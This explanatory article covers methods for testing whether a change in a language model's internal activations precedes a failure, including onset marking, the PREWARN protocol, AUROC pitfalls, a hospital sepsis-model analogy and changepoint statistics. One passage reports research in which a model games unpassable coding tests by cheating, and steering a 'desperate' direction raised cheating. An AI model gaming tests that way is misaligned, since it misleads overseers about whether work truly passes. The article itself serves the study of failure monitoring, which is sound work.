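# How to test whether a change inside a model really came before its failure

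## What it means to say that an internal signal precedes a failure

A precursor is a change inside an AI model that occurs before a failure begins and makes that failure more likely than in comparable runs without the change. A run is a single response, an agent's full attempt at a task, or an entire training run. The failure may be a wrong answer, a loop of repeated text or a program that cheats its tests. Interest in precursors is mostly practical. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, point out that only an alarm raised before the failure leaves time to stop the model, steer it or sample a new output.

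Many claims about precursors start with a failed run. A researcher looks back through the recordings and finds that something inside the model changed shortly before the failure. Whether that change was a precursor is a statistical question, and answering it requires a few terms.

### Activations, probes and scores

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for that token, called the activation. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines a 40-layer agent model in which each activation holds 2,048 numbers. People cannot read such a vector directly, so researchers reduce it to a single number, called the score.

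The usual tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations from examples whose outcome they already know. A linear probe computes

s = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w a list of weights and b a constant, both learned in training, and σ a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Some work skips the classifier and uses a direction instead. The researcher averages the activations of responses that show some trait, subtracts the average for responses that do not, and measures how far any new activation points along the difference. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies this recipe to 53 traits at each layer. In a model with 32 layers that would give 1,696 scores for every token.

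A score computed repeatedly during a run forms a series, which can be followed along three time axes. On the token axis, the score has a value for each token of a response. De Negri and colleagues use this axis to study responses that fall into repetition loops. On the step axis, the score has a value for each action an agent takes, such as a click or a command. The work on task difficulty cuts each agent episode after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reads the activation of the last token at four layers. The third axis runs through training. Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals, called checkpoints, and a researcher can give each one the same prompts to see how the score changes. A whole training run counts as only one independent unit, meaning one observation for statistical purposes, however many checkpoints and prompts it contains.

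### Onset, alarms and AUROC

The onset is the first point at which the failure is present. Whoever marks it has to do so without looking at the score, or the score's timing will influence where they place it. De Negri and colleagues, for example, place the onset of a repetition loop at the first token of the first loop, before a reader could see that the text repeats.

To turn a score into a decision, the researcher sets a threshold τ. An alarm occurs when the score reaches τ, and the first alarm is at time

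α = the smallest t for which s(t) ≥ τ.

With the onset at time o, the lead time is o − α, counted in tokens, steps or checkpoints. A positive lead time makes the alarm an early warning. An alarm at or after the onset is a detection. (De Negri and colleagues subtract the other way round, so their warnings have negative leads.)

A low enough threshold will raise an alarm before every failure, but also in runs without the failure. The false-alarm budget limits this by capping the share of those runs that may raise an alarm. De Negri and colleagues choose the lowest threshold that stays within the budget on one set of responses, then apply it unchanged to another. The second set is held-out data, meaning runs that were not used to find the signal or set its threshold.

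The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the most common summary of how well a score separates failing from non-failing runs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failing run scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failing one. An uninformative score gives 0.5 on average, and a score that ranks every failing run above every non-failing run gives 1.

Four runs are enough to compute it by hand. Suppose two failing runs have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-failing runs have scores of 0.6 and 0.4. There are four ways to pair a failing run with a non-failing one:

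| Failing run | Non-failing run | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | ½ |

The credits add up to 2.5, and dividing by 4 gives 0.625. The tie conventionally earns half a point because, as *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (2019) explains, the expected performance is the average of the pessimistic and optimistic readings. Here, the pessimistic reading counts the tie as an error and gives 0.5, and the optimistic reading counts it as a success and gives 0.75.

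This calculation does not take time into account. Each run enters as one number, often its highest score, and the AUROC is the same whether that peak came fifty steps before the onset or fifty steps after it. The result can therefore depend on when the signal is read. *Last Step Matters* (2026) follows an agent on a web-research benchmark and predicts failure from the confidence the agent states in words, which is an output and not an activation. The AUROC of this signal is 0.560 halfway through the run, barely above chance, and 0.933 at completion. A second model that monitors the agent's behaviour from outside scores 0.680 at the halfway point and 0.806 at the end, so it is the better predictor halfway through but the worse one at completion.

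### The three parts of a precursor claim

"The activations shifted before the failure" sounds like one statement, but it contains three.

1. The score changed. At some time, the change point, the distribution that generates the score became different, by more than the score's ordinary movement would explain.
2. The change came before the onset.
3. The change distinguishes runs that will fail from runs that will not. Among runs that have not yet failed at time t, those in which the change has occurred must go on to fail more often than comparable runs in which it has not.

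Any of these can hold without the others. An agent's score might jump whenever it opens a file, early in every run. That jump would be real and early, but it would not predict failure. A score might jump only in failing runs but always a few steps after the onset, which would make it useful for detecting failures but not a precursor. A score can also differ between failing and non-failing runs from the first token, so that it predicts the outcome even though nothing changed.

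A signal can appear to precede a failure for several other reasons. The score may drift for reasons unrelated to failure. A search through hundreds of series is bound to find one that happened to move at the right moment. Failures chosen because they were striking may not resemble the rest. A confounder such as run length can raise both the score and the chance of failure, so that the score reflects little more than the number of steps taken. The failure may also have already begun and caused the shift inside the model.

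### Two recent claims

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, recorded activations before the model had written any of its response. They took the activation of the last prompt token at layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers, and trained linear probes on it to predict how the full response would behave. They then used separate validation data to set a confidence cutoff, aiming for predictions that are right at least 90% of the time. Below the cutoff, the system makes no prediction and the model continues generating.

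The results depend heavily on the behaviour. For refusals and abstentions, the probes' confident predictions matched the model's eventual behaviour more than 90% of the time. The probes made confident predictions on over 83% of a set of malicious and harmless requests, but on only about 44% and 15% of two sets that mixed answerable with unanswerable questions. Errors in following a required data format were harder to predict, with confident predictions on little more than 8% of cases in two datasets and on none in a third. According to the conference abstract of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, a warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking, in which a prompt gets a model to break its safety training, by 91%. But Ashok and May found that the probes did no better than chance at predicting whether the model would pick a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

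This evidence is as strong as it could be about order, because the probe took its reading before any output existed. But it doesn't concern a change during the run. It is also unclear how much information the activation adds to the prompt, since a malicious request usually looks malicious and a person who read only the request might also predict the refusal.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for success on mathematics and coding problems in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 on one small mathematics model, against 0.64 for a predictor that used only the words of the question. Ashok and May's probes, by contrast, failed on wrong answers, probably because mathematics problems vary widely in difficulty, which a prompt can reveal, whereas a missing fact is harder to detect. In both studies, prediction from the prompt gets worse as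 more text follows it. Ashok and May found slightly lower accuracy on longer outputs, and Lugoloobi and colleagues saw the AUROC for another model fall from 0.78 to 0.64 when they raised its reasoning effort from low to high.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of research on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, makes a claim closer to the retrospective kind. The underlying paper, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), derives directions for 171 emotion words from the model's activations on short stories about each emotion. Anthropic then follows the score for "desperate" through a coding task whose tests no honest solution can pass. The score starts low, rises after each failed attempt, spikes when the model's reasoning turns to a shortcut that games the tests, and subsides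 once the shortcut has passed them. Anthropic suggests that such scores, measured during training or deployment, could serve as an early warning of misaligned behaviour.

The trace shows a spike, but whether it came before the failure depends on whether the failure starts at the cheating code or at the reasoning that leads up to it. In a steering experiment, Anthropic also added the "desperate" direction to the activations across a suite of similar tasks, and the rate of cheating went up. This is good evidence that the direction can influence behaviour. It doesn't show how often the score rises without steering in runs that end honestly, and a monitor's false alarms depend on that frequency.

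### An invented example

An invented example with numbers makes the same gaps easier to see. An agent makes 1,000 runs of up to 100 steps each, and 50 of them fail. At every step, a recording system stores a score for each of 20 directions at each of 32 layers, which makes 640 series and up to 64,000 numbers per run. A researcher picks out 10 memorable failures, plots their series, and notices one that jumps about 8 steps before the failure in 8 of the 10.

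It is an impressive picture, and it settles none of the three claims.

Whether the score really changed depends on how much it normally varies. A score that fluctuates will make sizeable moves at many points over 100 steps, and the researcher has not counted the jumps elsewhere in the same runs. The series is also the most striking of 640, so it would look unusual even if all of them were noise.

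Whether a signal came before a failure depends on when the failure began, and the researcher has not yet fixed that onset. The end of the run is often the easiest point to find, but it can come much later. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes a real web agent that had to search for cats in Seattle. The location field already contained Columbus, and the agent added Seattle without deleting the old entry, then submitted the combined text at step 3. It spent the remaining steps trying to repair the field until the environment ended the run at step 16. A jump in an internal signal 8 steps before the end of that run would fall at step 8, five steps after the failure began.

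As for telling failing runs from the others, the researcher has looked only at failures. Even if the 10 were a random sample of all failures, 8 out of 10 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and memorable failures are not a random sample. Suppose nonetheless that the share holds, so that 40 of the 50 failing runs in the invented example contain the jump. What the jump is worth then depends on the 950 comparison runs, the ones that did not fail, after the researcher has analysed them in exactly the same way:

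| Comparison runs with the jump | All runs with the jump | Share of those that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 760 of 950 (80%) | 800 | 5% |
| 47 of 950 (about 5%) | 87 | 46% |
| 10 of 950 (about 1%) | 50 | 80% |

In the first row, the jump does not help predict failure, because 5% of all runs fail anyway. The second row has the most false alarms that a 5% budget would allow, and slightly more than half of the alarms would still be false. The plots of the 10 failures would look the same in all three cases.

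## Fixing when the failure begins and what counts as a warning

The researcher in the invented example measured a jump against "the failure" without deciding at which step the failure began. That decision should come before anyone plots a score, because an alarm is early or late only relative to that step.

### Marking the onset without seeing the signal

Onset needs to be defined as an event that an annotator can identify from the output or the outcome alone. For a coding agent, it could be the first edit that breaks a passing test. For the web agent that searched for cats in Seattle, it could be the step at which the agent typed into a field that already contained another city, or step 3, when it submitted the combined text. Both are reasonable, but researchers have to choose one before the annotators begin.

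The annotators should then work without seeing the scores, so that the timing of a jump cannot influence them. Mixing in runs that did not fail also helps, since annotators who know that every transcript contains a failure tend to find one in each.

De Negri and colleagues followed most of this advice for repetition loops, in which a model repeats a phrase or pattern until it runs out of tokens. They studied Apertus-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, three open models, and capped every response at 4,096 tokens. They counted responses that ended on their own before the cap as healthy. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, labelled the rest using only the prompt and the response. Its instructions were not to count useful repetition as a loop, such as trying N = 41 and then N = 42 in a search. When it found a loop, it quoted the words where the pattern first appeared,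 and the researchers used the position of those words as the onset.

Four human reviewers then read the 1,024 capped test responses that the judge had ruled on. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops. Most of the 17 verdicts they overturned were on enumerations or searches that were still making progress. They agreed with the judge less often about where the loop began, keeping its onset in 92% of the confirmed loops for Llama, 87% for Mistral and 74% for Apertus. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the reviewers could see the judge's onset and its reasons while they worked. Because only one person reviewed each response, it is also unknown how often two reviewers would have agreed.

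A gradual failure may have no single onset that careful annotators would agree on. For the similar problem of deciding when a hospital patient first departs from the expected course, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, propose recording the onset as an interval. Reviewers see the record only as it stood at a series of fixed times, and they commit to each judgment before seeing what came next. Patients who later had complications are mixed with patients who did not. If t₁ is the last time at which the reviewers find no departure and t₂ is the first at which they find one, the onset lies after t₁ and no later than t₂. An alarm at or before t₁ therefore came before the onset, but the order is unknown for an alarm between t₁ and t₂.

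The two procedures define onset differently. De Negri's judge read the whole response and marked where the pattern began, although no reader at that point could have known that it would repeat. Yang's reviewers marked the later point where the evidence so far was enough to recognise the problem. Either definition is defensible, but an alarm that falls between the two points counts as a detection under De Negri's definition and an early warning under Yang's.

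### How a later onset turns detections into warnings

In the invented example, the score jumps about 8 steps before the failure in 8 of the 10 memorable runs. Suppose the researcher had counted back from the step at which each run visibly broke down, with an error message or a wrong final answer. A colleague who has not seen the plots now reads the eight transcripts and marks the first wrong action in each. One possible result, again with invented numbers, is this:

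| Run | Step of the jump | First wrong action | Visible breakdown | Lead over first wrong action | Lead over breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 24 | 39 | −7 | 8 |
| B | 47 | 52 | 55 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 58 | 50 | 67 | −8 | 9 |
| D | 62 | 62 | 70 | 0 | 8 |
| E | 40 | 37 | 47 | −3 | 7 |
| F | 73 | 76 | 81 | 3 | 8 |
| G | 55 | 41 | 63 | −14 | 8 |
| H | 80 | 78 | 88 | −2 | 8 |

All eight jumps are early warnings, with a median lead of 8 steps, if the failure begins at the breakdown, but only two are if it begins at the first wrong action. The median jump then comes 2.5 steps after the onset, even though the scores are the same. Moving every onset d steps later adds d to every lead, so any alarm that came less than d steps after the old onset becomes a warning.

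For this reason the earliest defensible onset makes the safest test. A jump that precedes it will also precede any later one.

De Negri and colleagues found the same effect in real data. Thirteen of the judge's 139 onsets on Apertus were off by at least 256 tokens, and in ten of these the judge placed the onset between 380 and 1,250 tokens later than the reviewer did. The errors mattered most on two sources of prompts that were not used in training. With the judge's labels, 58% of one probe's first alarms came before the onset, and the median alarm was 68 tokens early. With the reviewers' labels and the same probe and threshold, the share fell to 46%, and the median alarm came 33 tokens after the onset. This comparison included only 24 loops after the review, down from 26, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but a few onsets placed too late were enough to make the typical alarm look like a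 warning rather than a detection. On Llama and Mistral, where large errors were rare, the review made little difference.

### Classifying, detecting and warning

Once researchers have identified when a failure begins, they can test a monitor on detection and early warning, as well as on judging whether a finished response failed (classification).

A rule that classifies responses well may still give no warning of failure. De Negri and colleagues included a rule based only on length, which gives a score of 1 to the last token of a response that hits the 4,096-token cap and 0 to every other token. Their definition of a loop requires the response to reach the cap, so the rule separates loops from healthy responses almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.999 on each model. But it can never warn of a loop, because its alarm comes only at the last token, typically about 3,000 tokens or more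 after the loop has begun. Run length is also a confounder here. Even random token scores reach an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90, because a longer response has more chances to produce a high maximum.

In a second demonstration, De Negri and colleagues made two altered copies of the scores from each of three real probes on Apertus. In one copy they kept the highest score in each response and set all the others to the minimum. In the other they shuffled the scores at random within each response. Neither change affects a response's highest score, so both copies have the same AUROC as the real probe. At a false-alarm budget of 1%, however, only 1% to 2% of first alarms came before the onset in the first copy, compared with 95% to 96% in the shuffled one. Nobody could deploy the shuffled copy, because shuffling moves scores from inside the loop to the start of the response.

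Published evaluations also differ in how they count an alarm raised before the onset. By De Negri and colleagues' account, Kavumba and colleagues (2026), who study harmful text, count such an alarm as a success, but give equal credit to one raised partway through the first unsafe sentence. The Qwen Team (2025) count only alarms inside that sentence. Itkin (2026), who studies hallucinations, treats an early alarm as a miss. Huang and colleagues (2026) label agent runs only by whether they failed and measure lead from the end of the run, the practice that produced eight warnings out of eight in the invented example. Lead times from these evaluations therefore cannot be compared with one another.

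### The PREWARN protocol

De Negri and colleagues developed PREWARN (pre-onset warning evaluation) to test early warning directly. It applies to any failure with a marked onset. It needs a score for every token, a label for every response and an error budget β, and it has three steps.

The first is to set the threshold on validation data. For repetition loops, β is the false-alarm budget. (For harmful content, where a miss can cost more than a false alarm, the budget could instead limit the share of failures missed.) With H the set of healthy validation responses, the threshold is

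τ*(β) = the smallest τ at which no more than β·|H| responses in H raise an alarm.

A response raises an alarm exactly when its highest score reaches the threshold τ. Allowing false alarms on 5% of healthy responses therefore puts τ near the 95th percentile of their highest scores. For Llama, whose validation data contain about 3,350 healthy responses, that allows about 168 false alarms. The 5% limit holds only for those data, and guaranteeing it for new data would require a certified threshold.

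The second step is to run the monitor on the test responses with the threshold fixed, recording which tokens it flags and when the first alarm occurs. The third is to compare these flags with the onset. PREWARN's main measures are:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of failing responses that raise an alarm at any time |
| Early-warning rate | Among failing responses with an alarm, the share whose first alarm precedes the onset |
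| Lead | Median distance between first alarm and onset in the same responses |
| Warning coverage | Share of flagged tokens in the warning window, the 256 tokens just before the onset |
| Pre-window coverage | Share of flagged tokens before the warning window |
| Post-onset coverage | Share of flagged tokens from the onset onwards |

No single measure is enough. Suppose a response starts looping at token 2,001 and continues to token 4,096, and the monitor flags only token 1,200 and every token from 2,050 to the end. The first flag comes 801 tokens before the onset, so the response counts towards the early-warning rate. But the monitor flagged none of the 256 tokens from 1,745 to 2,000, and the flag at token 1,200 may have had nothing to do with the loop. Warning coverage has a different weakness, because a monitor can raise it by flagging more tokens everywhere. Comparing it with pre-window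 coverage shows whether the flags become denser as the onset approaches.

Some first alarms will precede the onset by luck. PREWARN estimates how many with a random monitor that flags every token with the same small probability q, chosen so that

the average of 1 − (1 − q)^T over the healthy validation responses = β,

where T is the length of a response. The expression 1 − (1 − q)^T is the chance of at least one flag in T tokens, so the random monitor is expected to use up the same false-alarm budget as the real one. In a looping response, which always has 4,096 tokens, the first random alarm is about equally likely to fall anywhere. If the onset is at token 1,000, the alarm precedes it with a chance of roughly 1,000/4,096, or 24%. Later onsets leave more room for lucky alarms, so the reference differs from model to model.

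### Results on repetition loops

De Negri and colleagues collected 3,630 prompts from seven sources and had each model answer every prompt 10 times. They kept all responses to a prompt in the same part of the data, so no prompt appeared in both training and test. Five sources supplied the training, validation and main test prompts. The other two, on competitive programming and medical reasoning, were used only for testing. Loops were uncommon, making up between 3% and 9% of each model's responses in the main test data (116 for Apertus, 284 for Llama and 315 for Mistral).

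The simplest probes in the comparison are "frozen" ones, which read the model's activations without altering them. In training, the 256 tokens before each onset counted as positive examples along with the loop itself, to encourage early alarms. The probes read layer 15 in Apertus and Llama and layer 5 in Mistral, and at a 5% budget they performed as follows:

| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
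| AUROC | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Early-warning rate | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Early-warning rate of random alarms | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Median first alarm | 172 tokens before onset | 137 tokens before onset | 108 tokens after onset |
| Warning coverage | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Pre-window coverage | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

On Apertus and Llama, the probes raised an alarm on nearly every loop, and more than half of those alarms came before the onset. Flags were about three times as dense in the warning window as before it. This is fairly good evidence that a change precedes the loop. Part of the pattern may reflect how long the response has run, though, because most healthy responses from these two models have ended by the time a loop typically begins. On Mistral, the early-warning rate is above the random level, but flags do not become denser towards the onset, and the typical alarm comes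 after it. The probe is still useful for detecting Mistral's loops, since it caught 99% of them.

On Apertus, the threshold that gave early warning of about 76 loops (a rate of 0.66) also raised false alarms on nearly 200 healthy test responses (5.6%).

Six rules that need no training, based on response length, repeated text or the model's confidence in its next token, gave much worse warning. The best of them reached early-warning rates of 0.30, 0.36 and 0.20 on the three models, little better than random alarms. De Negri and colleagues say this is because the text starts to repeat, and the model becomes confident about the next token, only after the first cycle of the loop is complete.

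AUROC would have been a poor guide to choosing a probe. De Negri and colleagues compared 27 ways of training one on Apertus. Ranking them by AUROC on validation data agreed only weakly with ranking them by warning coverage on test data (Kendall's τ of 0.33, where 0 means no association and 1 means the same order). Ranking them by warning coverage on validation data agreed much more closely with the test ranking (τ of 0.94). AUROC also stayed above 0.96 at every layer, even though warning coverage was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst.

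### How the results change with the budget and the data

The early-warning rate depends heavily on how many false alarms the budget allows. This table gives the rate for the frozen probes, with the rate for random alarms in brackets:

| Budget and test data | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, main test data | 0.43 (0.22) | 0.18 (0.32) | 0.08 (0.15) |
| 5%, main test data | 0.66 (0.25) | 0.59 (0.34) | 0.26 (0.17) |
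| 10%, main test data | 0.75 (0.28) | 0.72 (0.37) | 0.38 (0.20) |
| 5%, held-out sources | 0.46 (0.22) | 0.20 (0.14) | 0.12 (0.20) |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probes on Llama and Mistral do worse than random alarms. Only the highest scores pass such a strict threshold, and they usually occur deep inside the loop. Even on Apertus, the median alarm comes 38 tokens after the onset. Whether a signal precedes the failure therefore depends partly on how many false alarms the user will tolerate.

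The probe gives early warnings on more loops than random alarms do, even though its early-warning rate is lower. The rate covers only responses with an alarm, and random alarms miss most loops. On Llama at the 1% budget, random alarms fire on 7% of loops and precede the onset in about a third of those, or about 2% of all loops. The probe fires on 97% of loops and precedes the onset in 18% of those, or about 18% of all loops. Most of the probe's alarms, however, respond to a loop that has already started.

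On the held-out sources, the rates for Llama and Mistral drop to 0.20 and 0.12 at the 5% budget. Part of the drop may come from the threshold, since the false-alarm rate there was only about 0.3%, although the budget allowed 5%. The probes therefore ran under a much stricter limit than intended, and a strict limit also delays alarms on the main test data. Calibrating the threshold on the new sources might recover some of the warnings, but with more false alarms. Without testing such a threshold, it is hard to tell how much of the signal carried over.

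De Negri and colleagues also trained "adapted" probes, which add small trainable weight matrices to the layers below the probe and need a second pass through those layers. On Apertus, this raised warning coverage at layer 15 from 0.19 to 0.52 but the early-warning rate only from 0.66 to 0.70. Most of the new flags fell in responses that already had an early alarm, and many came long before the onset, which raised pre-window coverage from 0.06 to 0.35. A score that is high for hundreds of tokens before a loop may well predict the loop, but it does not show when a change happened. The adapted probes' results also varied by subject. On Llama's held-out loops, the probe at layer 6 gave an early alarm for 95% of the flagged failures in competitive programming and 2% of those in medical reasoning.

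De Negri and colleagues tried requiring 16 or 64 consecutive flags before raising an alarm, which should filter out stray alarms. At the same budget, this allowed a lower threshold and increased warning coverage, but the first alarm came no earlier because it had to wait for the full run of flags.

De Negri and colleagues note that defining the onset as later would make every alarm look earlier. They count a response that loops for a while and then stops by itself as healthy, so some of the false alarms may have detected real loops. The study did not test whether the probes can distinguish a harmful loop from repetition that the user asked for. The training method was chosen for loops alone, and nobody has yet used the alarms to stop or redirect a response.

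### The Epic Sepsis Model

In hospitals, a prediction can come before the official onset and still be too late to help, because doctors already suspect the problem. The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system widely used in the United States. It computes a risk score from a patient's electronic record every 20 minutes and is meant to identify patients who will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

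In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which (4.9%) involved sepsis. They took the highest score in each stay and calculated the AUROC three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions. They also applied the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6 out of 100.

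| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that clinicians suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Kamran and colleagues treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Once they removed the predictions made after such an order, the model was right about 5% of the time, no better than flagging patients at random.

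This is likely because the record contains the clinicians' own judgment. For instance, the model uses antibiotics as an input, so its score can rise because a doctor has already acted. Smith, in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, quotes Tjandra's warning that data recorded after a doctor suspects sepsis can make a model look strong without reflecting what would help in practice.

But the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 also reflects the difficulty of predicting earlier, when less information is available. The median number of orders on record was 22 at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger drop is consistent with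 it relying on clinicians' actions, but the drop in the model without their orders was more than half as large.

Differences in record length could also help explain why the AUROC was slightly below 0.5. The median sepsis patient met the criteria 5 hours into the stay, whereas the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours. If the comparison patients contributed scores from their whole stay, their highest score came from many more predictions, which would lower the AUROC.

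Epic disputed the broader conclusion. A spokesperson told Becker's that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published on its positive impact. A benefit to patients would matter more than an AUROC, but it would not establish that the score rises before doctors become suspicious, because an alert could help simply by prompting staff to act on a suspicion they already had.

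The result also doesn't carry over to every version of the model, so the size of the problem has to be measured for each one. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation of an updated Epic model in which the AUROC range fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

### Lead over a record and lead over recognition

Yang and colleagues put the distinction into a formula. Let A be the time of the alarm, R the first observable sign that people have recognised the problem, and E the time at which the event enters the record. Then

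E − A = (R − A) + (E − R).

The left side is the lead over the recorded event, which evaluations usually report. The first term on the right is the lead over recognition, and the second is the delay between recognition and recording. The monitor has no effect on this delay, yet a long lead over the event can consist entirely of it.

Their proof that the two leads can have opposite signs uses a deliberately simple case. A doctor's suspicion matches the disease perfectly, and at hour 1 the doctor orders a test for exactly those patients who have it. The model reads the order and raises an alarm at hour 2. If the event enters the record at hour 12, the model has an AUROC of 1 and a lead of 10 hours, even though its alarm came an hour after the doctor's suspicion. Recording the event at hour 22 would double the lead to 20 hours without any change to the model. The model uses no future information,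 so a check for leaked data would find no problem.

In practice, R is an estimate. A doctor may worry for some time before ordering a test, in which case recognition came earlier than the record suggests. Some orders are routine and reflect no suspicion. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the sign of recognition in advance and repeating the analysis with plausible alternatives.

The same formula applies to an AI agent. Suppose that in one run of the invented example, the agent writes at step 40 that its approach is not working, the internal score jumps at step 42, and an automatic checker rejects the result at step 60. The jump comes 18 steps before the checker's rejection but 2 steps after the agent's statement, so someone reading the transcript would have been warned earlier than someone watching the score.

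## Testing a jump in one series against drift and noise

After fixing the onset, the researcher still has to show that the score really changed. In run B of the invented example, the score jumps at step 47 and the first wrong action comes at step 52. Suppose the run continued to step 100, and the mean score from step 47 onwards was 0.8 standard deviations higher than the mean before it. That difference could be a real change or the kind of movement the score makes in any run.

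### Comparing the means before and after

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the scores and σ the standard deviation of their noise. For a possible jump after step k, the usual test statistic is

Z(k) = |mean of the scores after k − mean of the scores up to k| / (σ √(1/k + 1/(n − k))).

The denominator is the standard error of the difference when the scores are independent. In run B, k is 46 and n is 100, so the standard error is 0.20σ and Z(46) is 4.0. A researcher who had chosen step 47 in advance could compare Z(46) with 1.96, which noise alone exceeds 5% of the time.

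But the researcher chose step 47 because the score jumped there. Noise could have produced a large difference at any of the 99 possible splits, so the right statistic is the largest Z(k) over all of them. In a series of 100 independent, normally distributed scores without a jump, the largest Z(k) exceeds 1.96 about half the time. The critical value that limits false positives to 5% is about 3.1 if the researcher knows σ, and about 3.0 if they use the standard deviation of the whole series instead. The critical value rises slowly with the length of the series, to about 3.3 for 1,000 scores. Dividing the 5% equally among the 99 splits (the Bonferroni correction) would give 3.5, which is stricter than necessary because neighbouring splits use almost the same data. A search over many series needs a further correction.

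If the score soon returns to its old level, a comparison of everything before with everything after will dilute the jump. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *TUNE*, compare only the h scores on either side of k:

T(k) = √(h/2) · |mean of the h scores after k − mean of the h scores up to k| / σ.

The critical value comes from simulating many series without a change and recording the largest T(k) in each. A short window limits how far slow drift can push the two means apart, but it uses less data. With h = 10, the difference of 0.8σ in run B would give a T(k) of only 1.8.

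Another problem with the full series is that it includes the failure. Of the 54 scores after the jump in run B, 49 come from step 52 or later. The failure could have raised those scores, which would make the later mean higher even if nothing had happened at step 47. A test for a change before the onset has to stop at step 51, which leaves five scores after the jump. A difference of 0.8σ then gives a Z of 1.7, and the jump would have to be about 1.4σ to reach the critical value.

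### How autocorrelation shrinks the evidence

Even on the full series, the 4.0 in run B depends on the scores being independent. They rarely are, because the context at one step includes almost everything from the step before. When scores resemble their neighbours, the variance of their mean is

Var(mean) = (σ²/n) · [1 + 2 Σ (1 − j/n) ρ(j)],

where ρ(j) is the autocorrelation at a distance of j steps and the sum runs from j = 1 to n − 1. The simplest model is a first-order autoregression, or AR(1). Each step's noise equals φ times the previous step's noise plus a fresh independent amount, so ρ(j) = φʲ. In a long series the bracket approaches

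1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …) = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

As a result, n autocorrelated scores carry as much information about the mean as n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent ones, and Z shrinks by the square root of the same factor:

| Lag-1 autocorrelation φ | Increase in variance | Independent scores equivalent to 100 | A Z of 4.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 100 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 3× | 33 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 9× | 11 | 1.3 |
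| 0.9 | 19× | 5 | 0.9 |

If the scores in run B have an autocorrelation of 0.9, the jump is therefore unremarkable. (For a series as short as 100 steps, the formula slightly overstates the loss. The exact sums for two blocks of about 50 steps give 1.1 instead of 0.9.)

Per-token scores can be highly autocorrelated. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) trained a small network to score each token of a response for signs of hallucination. On text without hallucinations, the score had a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.94 and an autocorrelation time of about 22 tokens, so 100 tokens counted as only four or five independent ones.

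The researcher has to estimate φ, and the estimate can easily be too low or too high. With 100 steps and a true φ of 0.9, the usual estimate averages about 0.86, so the correction comes out too small. A real jump raises the estimate, because scores on the same side of it resemble one another, and this can make the correction large enough to hide the jump. It is safer to estimate φ from a stretch without a jump, or from comparison runs.

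Not every series follows an AR(1) model. Berkes, Horváth and colleagues (2006), in *On Discriminating Between Long-Range Dependence and Changes in Mean*, replace σ² with a more general estimate:

s² = γ(0) + 2 Σ (1 − j/(q + 1)) γ(j), summed from j = 1 to q,

where γ(j) is the sample autocovariance at distance j. The cut-off q has to cover the distances at which the scores still resemble each other. At φ = 0.9, the autocorrelation is still 0.35 after ten steps, so a cut-off of two or three would miss most of it.

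Autocorrelation weakens the evidence from averages, but it can strengthen the evidence from a single step. If neighbouring scores are usually close together, a sudden large move stands out. At φ = 0.9, the standard deviation of the change from one step to the next is σ√(2(1 − φ)), or 0.45σ. A jump of 2σ within one step would be 4.5 times as large as that. The jump of 0.8σ in run B is only 1.8 times as large, and noise alone would produce about seven moves of that size in 99 steps. (Some researchers treat a rise in autocorrelation as a warning sign in its own right, under the name of critical slowing down.)

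### Random walks, trends and long memory

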